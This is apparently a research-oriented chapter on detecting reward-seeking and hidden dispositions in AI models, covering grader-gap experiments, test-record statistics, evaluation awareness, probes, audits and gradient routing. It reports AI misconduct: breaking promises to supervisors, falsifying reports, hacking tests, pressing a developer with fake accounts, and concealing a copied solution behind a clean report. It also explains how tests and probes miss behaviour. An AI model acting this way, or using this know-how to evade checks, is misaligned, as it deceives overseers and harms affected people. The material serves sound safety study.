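| Follows the developers | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Never pushes | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always pushes | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gap measures how far an agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, so an agent with a gap of zero can still do harm, such as pushing people into rivers. Højmark and colleagues make the same distinction for coding models, where a model might have a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests without ever reasoning about what is rewarded.

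For most of their results they use log-odds instead of plain rates, because a rate close to 0 or 100% has little room to move:

Δ = logit(first rate) − logit(second rate), where logit(r) = ln( r / (1 − r) )

A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 percentage points, but the first raises the log-odds by 1.65 and the second by only 0.16.

### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from o3's capabilities training. They used three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They fine-tuned a separate model for each combination, 36 per checkpoint, and tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

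In these tests, OpenAI found that the grader's influence grew over the run, while that of other authorities changed much less. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, we would expect the gaps between the other authorities to grow as well. On average, the grader gained influence whichever authority opposed it. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on one task about keeping promises, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on two other sets.

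Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also set honesty against finishing the task. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and then can't complete its assignment without the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
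|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before any fine-tuning, so the documents didn't make an honest model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty largely stopped the model from breaking its promise. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

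The late checkpoint could easily pass an honesty test if it believed the test rewarded honesty. In that case, it would stop behaving honestly if it stopped believing that honesty was rewarded.

### Checking the method and its assumptions

Nobody knows the true disposition of an o3 checkpoint, so the team checked the method on models whose disposition was known. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each model's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to that model's training rather than the method, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

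Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a better check. It had separately trained two models to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests, a trick the documents never mentioned. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on one matter of style rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the one trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

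The method still depends on several assumptions. Fine-tuning produces a new model, but the conclusions are supposed to apply to the original, so the documents must change the intended beliefs and little else. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning. The model's concept of its grader must also match the grader described in the documents, and while working, the model must recall what it learned from them. Models sometimes recalled a preference when asked about it but not when writing code.

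The team had to revise its documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. On a new model, a gap of zero could mean that the model ignores the grader or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. A difference in how convincing the documents are could bias any single measurement of the gap, but it can't explain why the gap grows between checkpoints that received the same documents. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single measurement, although it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. A more capable model might also notice that someone had implanted the belief, and hide its response.

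### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester opens the route, makes it pay and sees no use of it in n trials. If the agent uses the route with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but it could also be high enough to produce about 10,000 uses in 10 million runs. Lowering the bound to one use in 10 million runs would take 30 million clean trials.

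Published tests often use far fewer than 3,000 trials. In Roth and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer file. Only 13 games had such a file, and each was run five times, so with at most 65 trials, the upper bound on its rate of doing so is about 5%. In games with a bug in the source code, the same model exploited the bug in 28% of runs.

The trials must also be independent. A tester who collects 30 answers to each of 100 prompts has 3,000 answers. But if each prompt either always triggers the behaviour or never does, the tester has run only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%.

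Choosing the situations well helps more than adding trials. Suppose the agent passes 3,000 trials at a prize of 100, one in a thousand situations in use has that prize, and the agent never pushes at other prizes. The upper bound on the rate of pushing across all use is then one in a million, or 10 pushes in 10 million runs. This works only for situations the tester has thought of, and the assumption about other prizes needs its own evidence.

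The bound also assumes that every use is detected. If the detector catches only a fraction s of uses, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so missing half of them doubles it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed a case. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude models had got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A later scan covered about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

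Finally, a record of a model's behaviour applies only to the weights that produced it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in which small Qwen models could exploit loopholes in coding problems, and recorded the step at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks. A model that rarely hacked before training could reach this point quickly, sometimes sooner than one that had hacked more often. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem all affected how long it took. A developer who continues training after a clean test therefore has to repeat the test.

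### Models that recognise tests

All of these bounds assume that the agent behaves in tests as it would in use. The Decoder reports an OpenAI experiment in which researchers asked a model whether it was being tested. The model recognised standard safety tests 98.9–100% of the time and labelled real conversations as tests 5.4% of the time.

In the worst case, a model never uses the route when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of 3,000 tests, only 30 trials are informative, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about tests unprompted, or may not act differently when it does. But in the same study, the model considered its developers' oversight in its written reasoning in up to 76% of standard tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. OpenAI also acknowledges that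 awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. In deployment simulation, OpenAI takes the beginnings of real conversations and has a new model continue them. The model labels these simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it does real ones. But OpenAI notes that the method covers only risks that occur above a certain frequency in current use. Ordinary conversations seldom give a model both a chance to act dangerously and something to gain from it, and tests designed to provide both tend to look like tests. Coding agents are also harder to simulate because they may make hundreds of calls to outside tools that the simulation would have to imitate.

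Models can also mistake reality for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

A model may behave better in a test because it has become better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos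 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may be better at detecting that they are being evaluated. The lower rate of misconduct is consistent with both explanations.

### How far people trust such evidence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of dangerous tendencies on whether they measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. It rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. None of the studies did well on the last criterion. They covered models available up to mid-2025, so the ratings leave out most of the hacking experiments described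 here. Many of those experiments also used artificial settings, so the same criticism applies to them.

Artificial settings can miss misconduct as well as exaggerate it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. Roth and colleagues similarly found that a model's hacking in one setting didn't predict its hacking in another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of runs where it could, but tampered with the opponent's prompt in only 5.7%.

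Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer combines such evidence. One of Anthropic's central claims is that severe misalignment unknown to the company and present across most situations is very unlikely. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion requires them to be at least partly independent. If earlier models also earned their good records by recognising tests, the experience with those models and the alignment assessment share a weakness. Anthropic itself says that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. For misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances, like Hacker-Opus's, it claims only that the expected harm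 is low.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

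The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions before publication. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had worked. That reason weakens as models become more capable, even if they pass every behavioural test.

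## Testing for the disposition inside the model

A model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, but its developers can also examine how it arrives at its choices. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Anyone with a copy of the network can record these numbers while it runs, or change them and see how its behaviour changes.

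### What to look for

Finding the person's position in the barging agent's activations is weak evidence of a disposition to push, because policy A, which never pushes anyone, also has to detect when the path is clear. Even an agent that predicts what a push would do can lack the disposition. A careful agent may predict that a push would put the person in the river and leave them alone for that reason.

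The telling sign is that the predicted effect on the person makes the agent more likely to push. To look for it, a tester can change the prediction and nothing else. The agent still sees a person on the path and a prize of 100, but the tester overwrites the activations that predict "river" after a push so that they predict "path". This resembles the thought experiment behind the instrumental control incentive, which also changes one variable's value and holds the rest fixed. Three agents would respond as follows:

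| Agent | Normally | With the prediction overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes in order to clear the path | pushes | takes the long way |
| Pushes out of habit | pushes | pushes |
| Never pushes | takes the long way | takes the long way |

The direction of the change matters too. In the version where sprinting along the riverbank earns a reward of 2 but knocks the person into the water, a careful agent refuses to sprint because it predicts the fall. If the tester overwrites that prediction, the agent starts sprinting. The prediction affects the choices of both this agent and the one that pushes to clear the path, but this agent was using it to avoid harming the person.

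The method can miss an agent that pushes out of habit. A policy can learn to push simply because high returns followed, without predicting anything. A tester who finds no prediction that pushing leads to the ice cream has evidence that the agent doesn't push as a means to it, but still needs behavioural tests to learn whether the agent pushes.

### Why the knowledge is probably there

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is general enough, a designer cannot keep it from knowing that pushing clears the path.

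Their agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a chain of up to n steps, such as reaching a gate and then the ice cream, or a choice between several chains. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another. Theorem 1 states that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of this probability, with an error of at most

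|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof extracts the estimate from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. For example, the agent might have to bet on whether more than k of its next n pushes will put someone in the river, taking a different first action for each bet. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so the value of k at which it changes its bet shows how often it expects a push to work.

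If a push works half the time and the agent has a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of up to 10 steps, 0.07 for up to 100 steps and 0.02 for up to 1,000. The bound is less informative for rare effects. If a push works once in a thousand tries, the bound at 100 steps is about 0.005, five times the true probability, so the agent could be competent without having learned about this route.

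The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of a finite environment whose rules never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The barging world would qualify only if the person could climb out of the river and the agent could carry on after reaching the ice cream. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is short-sighted, meaning it is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step, its policy puts no useful limit on the transition probabilities. This result offers little reassurance about a language model trained with MONA, because pretraining has already taught the model a great deal about the world.

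The theorem also leaves open where in the network the knowledge sits and what the agent does with it. An agent needs to know what a push does whether it is instructed to keep people dry or to soak them. Erasing that knowledge would make it worse at keeping them dry.

### Linear probes

The simplest way to read information from activations is a linear probe, which computes a score

s = u · h + b

where h is the list of activations at some point in the network, u is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers choose u so that the score separates two kinds of example, such as honest and dishonest answers. They often report the probe's AUROC, the probability that a random example of the first kind scores higher than a random example of the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

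In 2024, Anthropic tried probes on its planted-trigger models, which misbehave only when a certain cue appears in the prompt. The researchers took the activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", subtracted those for the same question followed by "no", and used the difference as u. Although this method used no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour, the probes separated prompts that would set off the behaviour from those that wouldn't, with AUROCs above 0.99. Similar probes worked across several base models and triggers, whether the bad behaviour was insecure code or insults.

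In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them in more realistic settings, such as a model concealing insider trading. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive answers. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a 1% false alarm rate means about 100 false alarms for every deceptive answer.

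*Telling FIBS* (2026) covers eight models with hidden goals. Each model denied its own goal, which was a lie, and also denied goals it didn't have. The researchers then removed the model's reasoning, asked whether it had responded truthfully, and applied a probe to the activations. The probe's median AUROC for telling the lies from the honest denials was 0.91, but four types of probe reached only 0.60 to 0.64 on a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The models' own answers to the follow-up question also had a median AUROC of 0.91, so on a typical model in this set the probe detected lies no better than asking the model did.

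A more complicated probe doesn't necessarily help. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves a limit on probes for triggers that behave like a pseudorandom function, a rule whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Policy B has a simple trigger and pushes when the prize is 100. A policy with a pseudorandom trigger might push at prizes of 13, 58 and 61, with no pattern that anyone could learn from examples. A complicated probe could memorise those examples, but by the theorem it would do no better than guessing on new ones. This is a worst case, and according to the paper, nonlinear probes may succeed where linear ones fail if the trigger is simpler.

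Even a perfect probe would not settle whether the disposition influences the model's behavior. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that probes mainly show what someone can decode from the activations, which the model may never use.

### Replacing activations

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had been trained only on lists of moves, but the researchers could use probes to determine from its activations which squares held black or white discs.

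The team then adjusted the activations partway through the calculation until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and let the network finish. If the network was using this internal board to choose moves, its predictions should now fit the altered board, and they did. On positions that could arise in play, the network averaged 0.12 errors measured against the altered board, compared with 2.68 when the team left the activations alone.

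A tester should run the same experiment on the barging agent's prediction of where a push will put the person. This is hard because the tester has to find the prediction first and can misread either result. If the agent stops pushing, the new activations may have been so unusual that they disrupted the network. The tester can check for this by changing the activations by a similar amount in a way unrelated to the prediction. If the agent keeps pushing, it may have a second copy of the prediction elsewhere in the network.

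### Awareness of graders in Anthropic's models

Nobody has isolated such a prediction in a leading language model. Developers instead look for signs that the model represents a grader at all. Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, the reports that accompany its major models.

For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from reinforcement learning and recorded activations at 50 random tokens in each. They used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short text descriptions, and had Claude judge whether each description was about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's written output did. A second check, which also covered episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, flagged the model as adapting its behaviour to game the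 grader in 0.5% of all episodes.

Anthropic doesn't trust these figures to be precise and thinks 5% may be too low, partly because sampling can miss cases. If a grader featured in 1% of an episode's tokens, 50 random tokens would miss it about 60% of the time. The tool can also report things that aren't there, which would make the figure too high.

For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, researchers sorted coding environments by how easily a model could exploit the grader. The model showed awareness of graders more often in the easily exploited environments, and showed awareness that looked exploitative almost only there. Both increased during training. Linear probes supported this pattern, but another tool, the sparse autoencoder, detected no grader awareness.

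In one transcript, a coding agent found the finished solution in the project's history and used it, then reported a clean result without mentioning the source. Its written reasoning presented the choice as ordinary engineering. A tool that translates the model's activations into text described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and "not just 'matching the grader'". The tool can make up details, so a striking example like this justifies further tests but doesn't prove a motive.

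The researchers tested whether grader awareness affects behaviour. They compared activations for the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" with those for a version that added that the Assistant was in training and would be graded. They then suppressed the difference while the model worked. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell. So the model's representation of the grader did affect its behaviour, at least in how it presented its work.

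Suppressing the representation changed the style of the answers more than the solutions, so the effect seemed mostly superficial. The researchers saw no severe increase in misconduct, but Anthropic didn't measure other effects. They note that strengthening the representation and checking whether the model hacks more would be more informative. They also ran these analyses on a version of the model that differed from the released one in important ways.

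Grader awareness was low in records of real use inside the company. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the presentation habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also have contributed to the habits. Højmark and colleagues, who measured the grader gap in o3, describe Anthropic's results as consistent with theirs but not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

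The same technique can address the problem of models that recognise tests. In 200 test scenarios, the researchers suppressed three directions in Opus 4.8 associated with being evaluated, and misaligned behaviour increased moderately. But suppressing unrelated directions, such as one representing the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it, also increased misbehaviour, though by less. Suppression made the model's output worse in general, which may explain some of the increase.

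In tests of Fable 5, three measures of the model's awareness of being tested were only weakly correlated with one another: probes, translated activations, and the model's own ratings of how artificial a scenario seemed. They may measure different kinds of awareness, or some may be unreliable. A low reading on one of them is therefore weak evidence that a model has mistaken a test for real use.

A model can also behave well while aware of a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated conversation with a user who was heavily dependent on the model. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and kept suggesting friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but translated activations from an early version of the model described the conversation as a scored exercise. The activations don't show whether the model would have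 behaved worse without a grader in mind.

During most of Fable 5's later training, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript but never used their scores as a training signal. If it had, training could have favoured models whose misbehaviour the probes couldn't detect. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the probes revealed, which selects for undetectable misbehaviour far less directly. But a developer who kept changing the training until the probes detected no more problems would face the same risk.

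### Blind audits

To measure how well these methods work, testers need a model whose disposition is already known. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit in which one team gave a model a hidden objective and other teams tried to find it. The model learned to do whatever it believed automated graders reward, including exploiting invented grader biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Training rewarded it for exploiting most of the 52 biases, and it also exploited some that training had not rewarded.

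Four teams had up to three days to investigate. The three with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much examining the activations helped, because the successful teams could also search the training documents that described the biases.

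In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company but did not train them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models.

Catching three saboteurs out of three is only weak evidence that the audit is reliable, because an audit that catches just 37% of saboteurs would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. By the same standard, the false alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

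The detection rate determines how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the disposition, and the audit never raises false alarms. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the audit catches 90% of models with the disposition, but only to about 6.5% if it catches 37%. These rates apply to saboteurs like those in the experiment, and a model that conceals its disposition could be much harder to catch.

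### Planted and natural dispositions

The same problem affects most tests of inspection methods, since researchers usually plant the dispositions they look for. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that this makes probes look better than they are. Training a model to behave one way for "2023" and another for "2024" creates a clean division in its activations. A disposition that develops gradually, in response to many features of a situation, may leave no such division. The argument is plausible, though nobody knows how cleanly natural dispositions divide a model's activations.

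Planting one disposition can produce others. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) mentions a model with a planted trigger for misaligned behaviour that also complied readily with harmful requests, although nobody had specifically trained it to do so. A tester who finds something unusual in such a model may have found this side effect rather than the planted disposition.

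Hacker-Opus is a better control in this respect because its misconduct came from reinforcement learning on real training environments, which should make it closer to what a developer might produce by accident. If an audit method finds no problem in Hacker-Opus, its failure to find one in a new model is weak evidence that none exists.

Good controls for the barging world would include agents that push to clear the path, agents that push out of habit, and agents that know what a push does but never push. The last group matters most for checking for false alarms, because a method that detects only the knowledge would flag every agent in it.

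### Confining the behaviour to removable parts

Another approach is to decide during training where in the network a disposition will develop. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep the flawed reward, so the model can still gain reward by hacking, but try to confine the hacking to a part of the network they can delete afterwards.

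They freeze a trained model and add two sets of new neurons to each layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Training then works as follows:

1. The model answers with both adapters switched on, and a monitor flags the answers it recognises as hacks.
2. A flagged answer changes only the forget adapter, at double strength.
3. An unflagged answer changes both adapters.
4. Alongside this, the model practises similar tasks that have no loophole, with only the retain adapter switched on.
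5. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

The main test used Qwen3-8B and the numbers game from Khalifa and colleagues' experiments. The monitor caught every answer that replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed all other hacks, such as deleting the rule that each number may appear only once. Before this training, the model hacked in 4.7% of its answers.

| Method | Rate of hacking afterwards |
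|---|---|
| Lower reward for flagged hacks | about 26%, by deleting the rule |
| Two adapters, no routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| Gradient routing, both adapters on | up to 38%, by replacing the test |
| Gradient routing, forget adapter deleted | nearly zero |

With the penalty, the model learned to use a hack that the monitor couldn't detect. With routing, the monitor had no effect on the reward, so the model gained nothing by evading it. The final model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original on a version of the game where hacking was impossible.

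Hacks that the monitor misses never became common in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that the forget adapter can absorb them. The model was already getting full reward from the visible hack, and finding another would have added little. Six small environments provided a better test. In one, a 135-million-parameter model answered questions such as what colour a banana is and earned a bonus for words like "actually" and "indeed", but the monitor missed "indeed". Penalising or filtering the flagged answers left the model using undetected hacks, while routing and deletion reduced both detected and undetected hacks across the six environments. In these tests, the researchers also penalised flagged answers when they trained the retain adapter alone.

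Ward and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. When prompted to hack, the model trained with routing did so in none of 99 new tasks. The rate was about 30% for both the model before fine-tuning and a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Filtering keeps a model from learning new hacks, but here it evidently left the existing willingness to hack in place. By the rule of three, the true rate after routing could still be as high as about 3%, and the researchers trained only one model per method. Without the prompt, most methods produced too few hacks for a clear comparison.

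The method depends on detecting some of the hacks. If what the forget adapter learns from the detected hacks has little in common with the undetected ones, the retain adapter can learn the undetected ones, and they remain after the forget adapter is deleted. The forget adapter can also learn useful skills, which are then lost when it is deleted. And if the model hacks in every answer, it gets no practice at honest solutions. The researchers chose settings where penalties were known to backfire, so the results don't show how often routing would be the better choice in practice.

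### Proving it from the weights

All of these methods test examples, whereas formal verification tries to prove directly from the weights that a statement holds for every input in some range. That would catch even a policy that pushes only when the prize is exactly 100.

Two calculations can prove that a very simple network has less than a 0.1% probability of pushing at every prize from 0 to 100, which no number of tests on individual prizes could prove. Suppose the logit for pushing is b + wx, where x is the prize, and the logits for the other two actions are both 0. The probability of pushing is below 0.1% if the pushing logit is below about −6.22. A straight line over an interval is highest at one of its ends, so if the logit is below −6.22 at prizes of 0 and 100, it is below −6.22 at every prize in between.

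In larger networks, the line relating input to output has bends. A common type of unit outputs zero until its input is positive, and then its output rises in a straight line. Each unit can therefore add bends, and a verifier has to check the straight pieces between them. With 300 such units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive units. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues still proved properties of networks of this size, which were designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They did so by ruling out large groups of combinations at once. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers have since handled larger networks, mostly to prove that small changes to a given input won't change the output.

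Understanding how a network works can shorten the proof. Jason Gross and colleagues showed this in 2024 with 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Short proofs gave good guarantees only when the researchers had understood the network accurately. Language models are also transformers, but they have billions of weights, and nobody understands them nearly as well.

A proof also needs a precise statement of what it should rule out. This is simple in the barging world, where "push" is one of three actions and the inputs are a position and a prize. For a recommender that should not change its users' political opinions, the statement would need a formula for how articles change opinions. The proof's value would then depend on how closely real users match that formula.
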